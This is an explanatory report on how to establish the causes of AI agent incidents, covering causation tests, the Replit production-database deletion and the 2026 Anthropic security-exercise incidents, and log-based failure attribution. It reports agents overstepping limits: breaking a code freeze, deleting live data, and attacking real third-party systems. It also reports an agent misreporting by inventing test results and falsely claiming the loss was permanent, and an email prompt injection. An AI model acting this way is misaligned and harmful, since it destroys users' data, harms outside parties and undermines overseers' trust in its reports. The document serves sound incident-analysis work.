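# Establishing the causes of AI agent incidents from logs, reruns and incomplete public reports

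## What it means to say what caused an agent incident

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing its next action. People use agents to write software, manage databases, search the web and make purchases, so a bad choice by the model can cause damage without a person acting on it. An incident is an event in which an agent's actions caused harm, such as the loss of a company's records. A near miss is an event in which an agent's actions could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or a safeguard.

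Investigators try to work out why an incident happened, usually to prevent another one and sometimes to settle who should answer for the damage. Aviation, healthcare and heavy industry have formal systems for this, but the practice is new for AI agents. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) pointed out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public databases of AI incidents draw on news articles and voluntary reports, which lack the records an investigator would need. They added that a draft European code of practice already called for "root cause analysis" of serious incidents, but the EU had not yet described how to do one.

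### How an agent run works

Suppose a developer asks an agent to "clean up the old data" in a company's database. The model only produces text, so it can't act on the database directly. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. It first assembles a prompt from the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built or deployed the agent), the developer's request and a description of the available tools. The model usually writes some reasoning, known as its chain of thought, and then a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs. In this case, the call might be a query that lists the tables. The scaffold checks the call against its rules and, if they allow it, runs the call and adds the result to the prompt. The model then runs again on the longer prompt. This loop repeats until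 the model gives a final answer, the budget runs out or a person steps in.

Permissions in the scaffold and the database determine what the agent can do. The scaffold may refuse certain calls or hold them until a person approves. The database's limits depend on the credential (the password or access key) that the scaffold presents. If that credential gives access to the live customer database as well as a test copy, only the scaffold's rules and the model's choices protect the customers' records.

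A trajectory is the full sequence of inputs, reasoning, tool calls and tool results in one run. Long trajectories can reach about two thousand actions. A complete trajectory shows what information the model had and what it did next, but not how the developer trained the model. It may also leave out the scaffold's code, the exact model version and everything the credential gave access to, so Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have system documentation and information about the tools as well as the activity logs.

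### One incident or many

Philosophers distinguish token causation, which concerns particular events, from type causation, which concerns kinds of event. "Why did this agent delete this database?" is a question about token causation, while "Why do agents delete databases?" is about type causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives the examples "The drought caused the famine" and "Drowsy driving causes crashes". Philosophers disagree about whether these are two kinds of causal relation or whether the general claim merely sums up particular ones. An investigator doesn't have to settle this, because the two questions call for different evidence either way.

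An investigator can sometimes explain a single incident from that case alone, given the trajectory, the permissions at the time, the model and scaffold versions, and ideally a way to rerun the agent with something changed. To learn which causes are common among incidents, investigators need many incidents, some knowledge of how they came to be recorded, and one set of rules for classifying their causes. To show that a factor raises the risk of an incident, they also need data on runs in which nothing went wrong. For example, if nine in ten deletions involved an over-broad credential, that is little evidence that such credentials raise the risk when nine in ten agents have one.

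People confuse the two questions in both directions. Tracing one deletion to a vague instruction doesn't show how often vague instructions lead to deletions, and a survey in which most deletions involved broad credentials doesn't show that the credential mattered in a particular case. Classifying incidents in order to count them can also hide the cause that mattered. Ezell and colleagues borrow an example from Paeth and colleagues (2025), in which the same vehicle had two self-driving accidents, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign. Under a coarse taxonomy, both would count as collisions with the same kind of technical cause, although they would need very different fixes.

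### But-for causes and contributing factors

The usual starting point for a single case is the legal but-for test, which counts a factor as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as by far the dominant explicit test for factual causation in the Anglo-American law of torts and crimes.

Return to the clean-up request. The agent lists the tables, finds several in the live customer database that nobody has changed for a year, reasons that these must be the old data, and deletes them. The developer had meant the test copy. The request was vague, the model was reckless with a command it could not undo, and the credential opened more than the job required. Now take these away one at a time:

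- Had the request named the test copy, the agent would have deleted test tables and nothing else.
- A more careful model with the same vague request would have asked first, and the developer would have said no.
- With a credential for the test copy alone, the same model would have issued the same command and received an error.

Each factor passes the but-for test, because the harm would not have happened without it. Calling one of them "the" cause therefore means choosing among several true answers, and the choice depends on what someone wants to know. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* separates three uses of the idea of cause: predicting what will follow from given conditions, explaining what did happen, and fixing responsibility. A database administrator who wants to prevent a repeat tomorrow will name the credential, because changing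 it is quick and works whatever the model does. A team choosing between models will name the model's recklessness. The developer's manager may well look at the request. Their answers are compatible, even if they sound like a disagreement.

Many things that nobody would call causes also pass the test. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Henry VIII's obesity was probably necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada. Likewise, the deletion could not have happened without electricity. The answer also depends on what the investigator puts in place of the thing removed. If the developer's request is removed altogether, there is no run and so no deletion, but this doesn't help explain the incident. Courts sometimes deal with coincidences by asking whether the faulty aspect of an act mattered, such as whether the speeding, rather than the driving, mattered to the crash. The same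 approach helps with agents. Investigators should vary how vague the request is and how broad the credential is, while leaving a request and a credential in place.

A contributing factor is one that made the harm more likely or worse, whether or not it was necessary. Suppose a stale comment in the company's code described the live database as "legacy", and the agent read it before deleting the tables. The agent might have deleted them anyway, but the comment made that more likely. If nobody had made a backup, that would also be a contributing factor, because it made the loss permanent when the tables could otherwise have been restored in an hour. When nobody can prove what would otherwise have happened, courts sometimes accept something close to this and ask only whether the harm would have been less likely without the act. With agents, the doubt can remain even when the evidence is complete,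 because the same model may act differently on the same prompt. The but-for question then becomes one about probabilities.

### When either cause would have been enough

The but-for test gives the wrong answer when two causes are present and either would have been enough on its own. Suppose the system prompt includes the line "remove unused tables without asking", the developer's message also ends "no need to check with me", and either line alone would have led this model to delete the customer tables. Removing just one of the lines would not have prevented the deletion, so by the but-for test neither caused it. Lawyers call this problem overdetermination and know it from the example of two huntsmen who independently and simultaneously shoot the same person. Each huntsman seems plainly responsible, although neither shot was necessary.

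The standard fix is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A factor counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was together sufficient for the harm, even if the set as a whole was not necessary. The system prompt's line, the model's readiness to obey it and the broad credential form one such set. The line is necessary within that set because the model and the credential would not have produced the deletion without an instruction to skip the check. The developer's line is necessary in the same way within a second set, where it replaces the system prompt's line, so both lines count as causes. An investigator who reruns the agent with only one line removed at a time can therefore miss both causes. Finding them requires a run with both lines removed and further runs with each restored alone.

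Critics of the NESS test object that it relies on dependable generalisations about which conditions are sufficient for an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their view that such generalisations hardly exist outside inorganic physical processes, least of all for human decisions. An agent's choice to delete a table is more like a human decision than like a fire, so the objection has some force here. If the model obeys the line in the system prompt in most runs and asks before deleting in the rest, the line was not strictly sufficient, and the investigator can say only that it was enough to make the deletion very likely. Some courts have avoided this difficulty by asking whether an act was a "substantial factor" in the harm. That test gives the right answer in the huntsmen case, but only because it leaves the meaning of "substantial" to intuition.

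### System, contextual and cognitive factors

None of these tests helps an investigator think of possible causes. Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for that. They modelled it on methods from aviation and other fields that treat an accident as the end of a chain running from an organisation's practices down to an individual's error. The framework sorts the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups.

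| Group | What it covers | In the invented deletion |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding | Training that rewarded finishing over asking; a scaffold with no approval step before deletions |
| Contextual factors | Task definition, tools, information | The vague request; the over-broad credential; the stale comment |
| Cognitive errors | Failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action execution | Taking "old data" to include live tables; deleting without considering a question to the developer |

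System factors stay the same from one use of the agent to the next, so a single one can cause a whole class of incidents. Contextual factors are specific to a deployment or task. Cognitive errors arise from these two kinds of factors and are the last step in the chain before the harm. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only for observable flaws in the agent's outputs or actions, and do not assume that it thinks as people do.

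Sorting the invented deletion this way shows that the phrase "a reckless model" covers both an error in this run and a disposition that training may have produced. The trajectory can document the error, but a claim about the disposition needs more runs, and a claim about its origin needs the developer's training records. The groups overlap for some factors. The reward signal used in training, for example, is part of the system but also encodes a task. Ezell and colleagues advise putting such a factor in whichever group best points to a remedy.

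The framework produces hypotheses, and its own worked example lacked the evidence to go further. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, through which hidden instructions in an email could lead the agent to reveal confidential data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could identify a system factor (the scaffold failed to filter the input or the output) and a contextual factor (the malicious email), but not the cognitive factor. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from a trusted user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Without the model's reasoning and the detailed logs, nobody outside Microsoft could determine which had happened or properly judge whether the company's fix was adequate.

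### Where the investigation stops

Each cause of an agent incident has another behind it, so investigators can reach different verdicts that all rest on real but-for causes. Suppose an agent deleted database tables because the request was vague. An investigator who stops at the request will blame user error and recommend clearer instructions. One who asks why the model did not seek clarification will blame the model and may recommend a different one. An investigator who also examines the scaffold will find that it let an irreversible command through on a credential that was too broad, and will call the incident an engineering failure. One who traces the model's behavior back to its training will blame the model's developer.

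Some reasons for stopping are good, as when a company that bought the agent looks for causes within its reach because it cannot retrain the model. A weaker reason is familiarity. *The Need to Understand Why Things Go Wrong*, a chapter on accident investigation, repeats Nietzsche's observation that people tend to settle for the first interpretation that explains the unknown in familiar terms. Dekker (2017), in *The Field Guide*, a handbook on human error, goes further and denies that root or primary causes exist. Even if they do exist, it is reasonable to want investigators to state where they stopped and why.

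Four incidents from 2026 show how much can depend on what counts as a cause. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed three of them on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* and a fourth on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All took place in security exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular, in which the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. Anthropic's prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available. The prompts set no limits on where to search, and the models ran without the safeguards included in released products. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours. Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security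 vendor's database. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, taking user data and deleting records. An internal research model broke into unrelated third-party systems and stopped once it recognised a real company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented it from doing so. The model then broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

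In July Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs the test. In September it still believed that none of the incidents would have occurred had the environments been isolated as intended, so the misconfiguration remained a but-for cause. But it now emphasised recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models read the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. New evidence accounts for part of the change, because Anthropic had since tested the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation, which in July it had largely taken at face value. The rest of the change depends on how far back one traces the causes. When a developer makes that choice, a reader may fairly keep in mind that a wrong network setting is a fault in test infrastructure Anthropic shared with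 a contractor, whereas recklessness is a fault in the models it builds. Anthropic then looked further back, at the models' training, and found no single root cause for the biased reasoning.

The choice also affects which other cases an explanation applies to. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) noted that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so correcting the misconfiguration in Irregular's exercises would not have prevented this incident.

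## The Replit database deletion of July 2025 and its rival explanations

In July 2025 an AI agent deleted the live database of an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building, and the people closest to the event explained it in different ways. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a company that organizes events and an online community for software founders. He was not a programmer and was trying out Replit, a platform on which users describe an app in plain language and an agent writes and runs the code, a practice called vibe coding. The agent ran on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Lemkin posted about the trial on X almost every day, and most of what the public knows about the deletion comes from those posts and their screenshots. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that he did not post his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events.

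### From the first prompt to the rollback

*Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025) arranges Lemkin's posts into a timeline that starts on July 10. The first days went well. By July 13 the agent was adding invented people to the app's database and overwriting it without asking. On July 16 the agent wrote that it had made up test results and had been "lazy and deceptive". Lemkin had therefore seen the agent alter data without permission several days before the deletion.

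Lemkin tried to protect his work with a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program. A software team can enforce a freeze by locking the code, but Lemkin's was only an instruction to the agent. The project also had a file of standing instructions, replit.md, which according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence* required the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. The platform did not block changes that violated these instructions.

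Lemkin spent July 17 rewriting the app's main pages with the agent. Late that day or early on July 18, the agent told him that the database appeared empty. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces his July 18 post announcing that the agent had deleted his production database, the live one behind the published app. According to the agent's own messages, the database had held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, figures that Lemkin's company later repeated. The records were real, but heise online reported that Lemkin described the app as a demo and put his loss at about 100 hours of work.

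The agent then told Lemkin that he could not get the data back, saying that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version, but the rollback worked. Lemkin's post about the successful rollback is dated July 18 in LatestLY's copy and July 19 in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), so the data were missing for about two days at most. Some outlets still repeated the agent's mistake as fact. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* reported that Replit had no rollback features, and CPO Magazine reported that the agent had deleted the work "irrevocably".

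On July 20 Lemkin tried another freeze and posted that nobody could enforce one on such a platform. By his account, the agent broke the freeze seconds later. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied publicly the same day that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He promised a refund, several platform changes and a postmortem (a written account of an incident, its causes and the fixes).

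### What the agent confessed to

PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool* quotes messages in which the agent first suggested that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data". It later wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission because it "panicked" on seeing that the database appeared empty. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Lemkin asked the agent whether it had "deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze", and it said yes in almost the same words. It then listed its failings and, at his request, rated the severity of its actions at 95 out of 100.

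Leading questions are a poor way to obtain evidence, but one can't account for the whole confession here, because heise online places the agent's admission about the command before the request to confirm the deletion. Experiments on models' self-reports give general reasons to doubt such messages, and some of this agent's statements can also be checked against facts about the case. It wrote that it had destroyed "months" of work, but the project was about a week old. It also wrote that the loss was permanent, which was false, and that business operations were "completely down", which is hard to reconcile with a demo app. Each statement made the damage sound worse than it was, so the agent's readiness to accept blame is weak evidence that it correctly explained how the deletion happened.

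The proposed mechanism also has problems. The push command belongs to Drizzle, a database toolkit. It compares the table structure described in the app's code with the structure in the database, then changes the database to match. This can destroy data, for example by removing a column that the code no longer mentions. In the longer quotation in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, the agent said it had thought the push was safe because Drizzle reported "No changes detected". If that report was accurate and described this push, the push had nothing to change and could not have emptied the tables. Yet the agent also told Lemkin that the command had dropped his tables and replaced them with empty ones.

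The timing is just as awkward, since by the agent's own account the database looked empty before it ran the command. At least three sequences of events could lie behind that statement:

- **The agent had already run a destructive command.** Later queries came back empty because of it. In that case the empty database was a result of the deletion and can't have been the motive for it.
- **Something else had emptied the tables, and the push changed nothing.** The agent still broke the freeze, but the command it confessed to did not cause the loss.
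- **The tables were full but looked empty, and the push destroyed them.** A failed query or a connection to the wrong database could have misled the agent. This sequence matches the confession best, but the "No changes detected" message would then have to be wrong or to come from an earlier check.

A mistaken connection is plausible. In *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a post on Replit's user forum, a user complained that the agent had connected to a different production database, and that correcting the agent and finding the right database took eight hours. This is one anecdote about another project, but it shows why an investigator should confirm that an apparently empty database is the correct one.

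The Drizzle message is consistent with the tables already being empty, because an empty table can have the exact structure the code describes. Masad's public statement that the agent "deleted data from the production database" suggests that some action by the agent removed the data, and his company was able to check, but he did not name the command. A log with the time of each query, command and result would probably show which sequence of events occurred.

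### Four accounts of the cause

Lemkin's initial explanation was that the agent had disobeyed him. He asked on X how anyone could use a tool in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". The second broken freeze, on July 20, gives this some support, since it shows the agent ignoring such instructions more than once. The number of warnings about the freeze is less certain. The Register quotes him as saying that he told the agent eleven times in capital letters "not to do this", directly after describing a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created. His company's later account, SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, says the eleven warnings were about the code freeze. The chat log would show what he had forbidden and when.

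The explanation also depends on whether the model's prompt included the freeze at the relevant step. A scaffold can shorten a long conversation or leave a file out of the prompt, and an agent that never received the freeze at that step did not meaningfully disobey it. The agent quoted replit.md accurately after the deletion, but it could have read the file only then. If the freeze was missing from the prompt, the scaffold would need fixing; otherwise, the model's handling of instructions would need attention. The choice of model might matter too, because heise online reported that Lemkin was apparently using Sonnet 4 instead of Opus 4 at that point, for reasons of cost and performance.

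Masad emphasized that an agent doing development work had been able to reach production data. This is the best-documented explanation. PulseAugur, a news aggregator, carries the opening of a Replit announcement confirming that until then its apps "used a single database for both development and live customer data". Rebholz agreed that the failure to separate development and production data was the main problem, and that basic software practice would have avoided the incident. In TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, the Forrester analyst Andrew Cornwall said more generally that software development "should never rely on AI guardrails alone".

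SaaStr itself later agreed with much of this. In its later account, it calls the shared database "the biggest issue" and lists the broken freeze after it. It also asks "Our fault?" and explains that the team had never imagined the preview and the live app would share one database.

Critics blamed Lemkin himself. The Stack asked whether he expected to get results by scolding a language model like a disobedient employee, and whether he had accepted its output without question and without reading the manual. This criticism contains two claims about different parts of the harm. The first is that Lemkin mistook a chat instruction for an enforced restriction, which could help explain the deletion. The second is that he did not know about the rollback, which could help explain only how long he believed the data were lost. Replit's quick-start guide did state that a rollback reverses "any database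 changes" as well as edits to the code.

Lemkin had no proper lock to use, which weakens the first criticism. SaaStr maintains that nobody could have enforced a true freeze within Replit's architecture at the time. A better-informed user could have exported a copy of the data or stopped using the agent, and either step might have prevented the loss. But Replit advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" and promoted its product to people with no coding skills, so the user's misunderstanding is partly a problem with the product as well. The critics have a stronger case on the rollback, and Lemkin has conceded some of it. He told Fortune that if he had known then what he has since learned, he would have challenged the agent's statement about the database and found it was wrong.

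The agent's own explanation for the deletion was that it had panicked. Nobody outside could verify that the model felt panic, but an investigator could test whether the empty query results made the agent more likely to run the push command. They could rerun the agent many times from the step where it received the results, half with empty results and half with full ones, and compare how often it ran the command.

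The table sets out what each account implies, what would test it, and how much of that evidence is public.

| Account and who holds it | What it implies would have prevented the harm | Log entry or rerun that would test it | Is that evidence public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent disobeyed (Lemkin) | An agent that kept to the freeze would not have run a destructive command | The full prompt just before the command; reruns from that step with the freeze present and absent, and with Opus 4 in place of Sonnet 4 | Partly. Screenshots quote the instruction, but the prompt is not public and neither are any reruns |
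| An agent in development could reach production data (Masad) | With separate databases, the same command would have affected only development data | The database address and permissions in the agent's session; the same command on a copy of the project with two databases | Mostly. Replit confirmed the shared database, but the session's settings are not public |
| The user mistook an instruction for a lock and did not know about the rollback (critics) | A better-informed user would have protected the data beforehand, or recovered it sooner | The chat log; what Replit's screens and guides told users that week; the times of the deletion and the restore | Partly. The rollback guide is public, but the full chat and exact times are not |
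| The agent panicked (the agent, when pressed) | With normal query results, the agent would not have run the command | The query results and chain of thought before the command; reruns with empty and full results | No. Only the agent's later messages are public |

### Replit's fixes

Masad wrote on July 20 that his staff had worked over the weekend and started to separate development databases from production ones automatically. He pointed to a one-click restore and promised a fix that would make the agent search Replit's documentation, because it had lacked "the proper internal docs". He also promised a chat-only planning mode in response to complaints about the code freeze. According to Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), which condense the posts on Replit's blog, the company announced the separate databases on July 21, in beta for new apps, with existing apps to follow.

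Separate databases match Masad's account most directly. They would have protected the live records whether the agent had ignored the freeze, never received it or reacted badly to an empty query. So their effectiveness can't help anyone choose between those explanations.

Replit also seems to have planned this fix before the incident. *Safe Vibe Coding*, an undated Replit blog post, announces separate development and production databases alongside a new security scan, and Replit's May 16 changelog (Replit, 2025) presents the scan as new. If both describe the same launch, Replit had announced the separation about two months before Lemkin lost his data. The blog post also describes operating-system restrictions that kept the agent from accidentally erasing key files. Replit therefore probably knew of the general danger, and its choice of fix in July is weak evidence of anything it learned by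 investigating this deletion.

The documentation fix addresses the agent's false statement about recovery, on the assumption that the agent did not know about the rollback. Lemkin said that the agent had lied, whereas SFist reported that Replit attributed the statement to "hallucination", a model's confident invention of facts. Records of the documentation available to the agent and of its reasoning before it answered would help distinguish these explanations. The fix would be useful in either case, but it is less likely to help with an agent that knew the truth and concealed it.

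Replit later launched the planning mode as Plan Mode, which addresses part of Lemkin's complaint by letting users discuss a project with the agent without any changes to the code. It works only while the user has it switched on, and before the launch SaaStr doubted that such a mode would truly enforce a freeze. Someone who types "no more changes" in the ordinary building mode still relies on the agent to comply.

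None of the announced changes addressed the model's tendency to ignore instructions or act rashly when a query returns no results. Replit did not train the Claude models, so this omission is not evidence against the model's behavior as a contributing cause.

The separation is now a standard part of the platform. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database while the published app uses the production one. Thom's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* describes an automated process for managing changes between the two databases, so a harmful change to the tables could in principle still reach live data. Recovery has also changed, and Replit's *Data recovery* now describes restoring a development database from a checkpoint and a production database to a chosen point in time.

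### The missing postmortem

Masad promised that Replit would conduct a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened" and how it could respond better in future (Gil, *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*). Replit does not appear to have published one. None of the seven posts Plushcap lists for the company's blog in July 2025 is a postmortem. Replit may have completed one and kept it private.

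The closest substitute is Replit's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, a 589-word post dated July 29. It names Lemkin and presents the new features as a way to prevent similar problems. Plushcap's summary mentions rollbacks, separate databases, better use of documentation and the planned chat-only mode, but no reconstruction of the run. An investigator couldn't learn from a list of features which command removed the records, what the agent had read beforehand or when the data came back.

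Masad gave an interview to the business magazine Fast Company, which published it the following week as "Replit CEO: What really happened when AI agent wiped Jason Lemkin's database". The Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes the opening, in which the magazine plays down the event as "not a catastrophic software failure" and warns that vibe coders may misunderstand what agents can do, which is close to the critics' view. The opening also reports that Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code and found the records gone when he returned. A summary of Fast Company's *Replit CEO* repeats the agent's explanation that it had panicked. The interview is useful evidence of Replit's position, but it can't replace the logs, especially when the agent's confession is disputed.

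### Which accounts can be true together

Lemkin and Masad each name a possible but-for cause, and both can be right. If the agent ran a destructive command against his instructions, and the command reached live data because there was only one database, then the records would have survived if the agent had obeyed or if the live data had been in a separate database. The critics' explanation is compatible with both accounts. Lemkin could have kept a separate copy, and he did at first believe a false statement that the manual contradicted. Masad's view that the deletion "should never be possible" conflicts with the harsher criticism of Lemkin only over who was responsible for preventing it.

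The explanations contradict each other only on narrower points, such as whether the push found nothing to change or replaced full tables with empty ones, and whether the agent's false statement about the rollback was a deliberate lie or an honest error. The reports also differ on who recovered the data. Fortune wrote that Lemkin did it manually, while Fast Company credited Replit. This affects the critics' case, because ignorance of the rollback matters more if Lemkin could have used it without the company's help.

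The evidence is strong enough to treat the shared database as a but-for cause, provided that the agent's action did delete the records, as Masad stated. The agent probably disobeyed the freeze, but this explanation depends on the freeze having been in the prompt. Panic is the least certain of the four explanations because its only source is a set of messages that contradict each other and contain several errors. Nobody outside Replit can say which command caused the data loss, or how often the same model would have run it from the same point. Replit could identify the command by publishing the relevant part of its log, but estimating the frequency would require repeated runs with the original model, prompt and database state.

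## Reconstructing a run from logs and finding where it went wrong

Even the full log of Jason Lemkin's Replit run would leave some questions about the deletion unanswered. A log can show the order of the commands, but testing whether the model, the scaffold or the permissions were at fault requires other records, some of which are never in the log.

### The records an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues group the evidence into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. They want the activity log to cover every component, including the inputs and outputs of the scaffold's filters and parsers as well as the model's. The table pairs each record with a hypothesis it can test. The examples come from the invented case of an agent that deleted live customer tables when a developer asked it to clean up old data.

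| Group | Record | A hypothesis it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | System prompt | A standing instruction told the agent to act without asking |
| | User's messages | The request did not name the test copy |
| | Files, web pages and other text the agent read | A stale comment or a hidden malicious instruction misled the model |
| | Inputs and outputs of the scaffold's components | The scaffold dropped an instruction, or passed a command it should have stopped |
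| | Chain of thought | The model overlooked a warning, misread it, or understood it and carried on |
| | Tool calls and answers | The agent itself issued the destructive command |
| | Timestamps and session identifiers | The tables were already empty, or another session emptied them |
| System documentation and access | Training documents and change logs | A recent update to the model or scaffold introduced the behavior |
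| | Exact model version and settings | A different version would have acted differently |
| | Access to the model and the scaffold's code | The same prompt leads to the same command again |
| Tool information | Tool version, instructions and known errors | The tool did something its instructions did not describe |
| | Credentials and permissions | The agent could reach more than the task required |
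| | State of the database before, during and after the run | This command caused the loss |

Ezell and colleagues match only three parts of the activity log to cognitive errors, namely the chain of thought, the model's actions and the metadata. Without such records, they could not identify the cognitive error behind EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Copilot.

Users and companies hold some of the evidence. The user may be the only one who knows which accounts the agent could use or which software was on the machine. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds the company's records of design changes after launch, safeguards and approval procedures. These records could show that someone had switched off the approval step for deletions a week before the run, which the run's log would not reveal.

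Investigators may also have little time before logs are deleted. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could also get agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. It therefore makes sense to ask on the first day for all logs to be preserved, before anyone knows which ones matter.

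### Where logs fall short

Developers may hide a model's chain of thought from users, in which case the customer's copy of a log shows the request and the command but not the reasoning between them. The customer can still ask the agent for its reasons afterwards, as Lemkin did, but the answer is new text rather than a record of the earlier reasoning.

Long runs create another gap. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a run exceeds that limit, many scaffolds replace the older steps with a summary, which is called compaction. As with Lemkin's freeze, the full list of steps then doesn't show what was still in the prompt, and the summaries alone don't show what information the model had earlier. Compaction can also change how the model describes its situation. Anthropic stopped the recorded run of Claude Mythos 5, the model that published malicious software during a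 security exercise, at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It almost never acknowledged that they might in the stretch before the second of two compactions, but did so in about 40% of answers just after it. An investigator should therefore mark every compaction on the timeline and get the exact prompts from just before and after it. Sidhu and colleagues warn that current agents' memory systems may not support this kind of tracing.

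Logs may also name a product without naming the model behind it. Replit's agent used two Claude models, and a log that recorded only "Replit Agent" would not show which one ran the command. The log also needs the scaffold's version number, because a company can change a prompt template or a filter without changing the model.

An agent may not see all the effects of its actions. When a database tool returns "done", the log records that text, not the state of the database. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a browser agent that logs only screenshots, which may not show whether someone had agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session. To establish what happened to the data, investigators need the database's log, network records or a copy of the data from before the run. They also need to know that nobody, including the agent, has altered those records.

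### A seven-step log

Suppose the company in the invented case has a live database called `shop` and a test copy called `shop_copy`. This time the developer's request is clear, and the log reads as follows.

| Step | What the log records | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer writes "Clean up the old data in the test copy." | The developer thought the live data were safe |
| 2 | The agent asks the database tool for a list of databases. The result names `shop` and `shop_copy`. | The model could tell the two apart |
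| 3 | The agent asks to connect to `shop_copy`. The result is "Timed out. Using default connection." | The default connection was the live database |
| 4 | The scaffold replaces steps 1 to 3 with a summary: "Task: remove old data. Connected to shop_copy." | The model never saw the warning |
| 5 | The agent lists the tables. Five have not changed for a year. | These were customer tables |
| 6 | The chain of thought reads "Test tables, safe to drop." The agent sends a command to drop all five. The result is "5 tables dropped." | The model believed it was working on the copy, and the customers' records are gone |
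| 7 | The agent reports that it removed five old tables from the test copy. | The agent was honestly mistaken |

The inferences on the right are all plausible, but none is in the log. The scaffold's configuration would show where the default connection led, and the database server's log would show which database received the command. The inference that the model never saw the warning depends on how this scaffold writes its prompts. Some scaffolds keep the latest messages in full next to the summary, in which case the warning would still have been in the prompt at step 5. Investigators would need the prompt itself to check this. The deleted records may still exist in backups, which the agent never mentioned.

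The sentence in the chain of thought is the easiest one to read too much into. The log shows that the model wrote "Test tables" before it sent the command, but not that this sentence led to the command, or that the model would have stopped if it had written something else.

Two careful people could also disagree about where this run went wrong. Someone working back from the damage would probably stop at step 6, where the agent dropped tables without checking which database it was in. Someone reading from the start would notice the tool's silent switch at step 3, and then the false summary at step 4.

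### Searching for the decisive step

Reading a log this closely takes time, and real runs can be hundreds of times longer, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. In this task, called automated failure attribution, a model receives the log of a failed run and must name the agent and the step responsible. Most of this work is on multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a task. For example, an agent that searches the web may pass a wrong figure to an agent that writes code.

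*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem as finding the decisive step, the earliest step whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Let Ω(τ) be 1 if a run τ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let R(τ, t) be the run that results from replacing the action at step t with a correct one and rerunning everything after it. For a failed run, where Ω(τ) = 0, the decisive step is the smallest t for which Ω(R(τ, t)) = 1. The agent that acted at that step is the responsible agent.

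They tested three ways of searching a log:

- **Whole log at once.** The model reads everything and names an agent and a step. This takes one question, but the decisive detail may be buried in a long text.
- **Step by step.** The model reads the log from the start and decides after each step whether the decisive error has just happened. It looks at each step closely but has to judge it without knowing what came later, and a log of 2,000 steps may need 2,000 questions.
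- **Binary search.** The model says which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. About 11 questions are enough for 2,000 steps, but one wrong answer early on sends the search to the wrong part of the log.

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 hand-labelled failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and only 14.2% for identifying the exact step where the run went wrong. Accuracy fell as logs grew longer.

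One response was to train a model for the task, which needs far more labelled failures than people can produce. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, made the labels automatically. For each failed run, a second model, given the right answer, proposed a small correction at each step in turn. They reran the system from each correction and labelled the first step whose correction led to success. For each successful run, they deliberately damaged one step and kept the run if it then failed. This produced more than 2,000 labelled failures, which they used to train a small model with 8 billion parameters. It found the exact step that caused the failure in 20.7% of Who&When's hand-crafted cases and in 37% to 43% of its automatically generated ones, which tend to be shorter.

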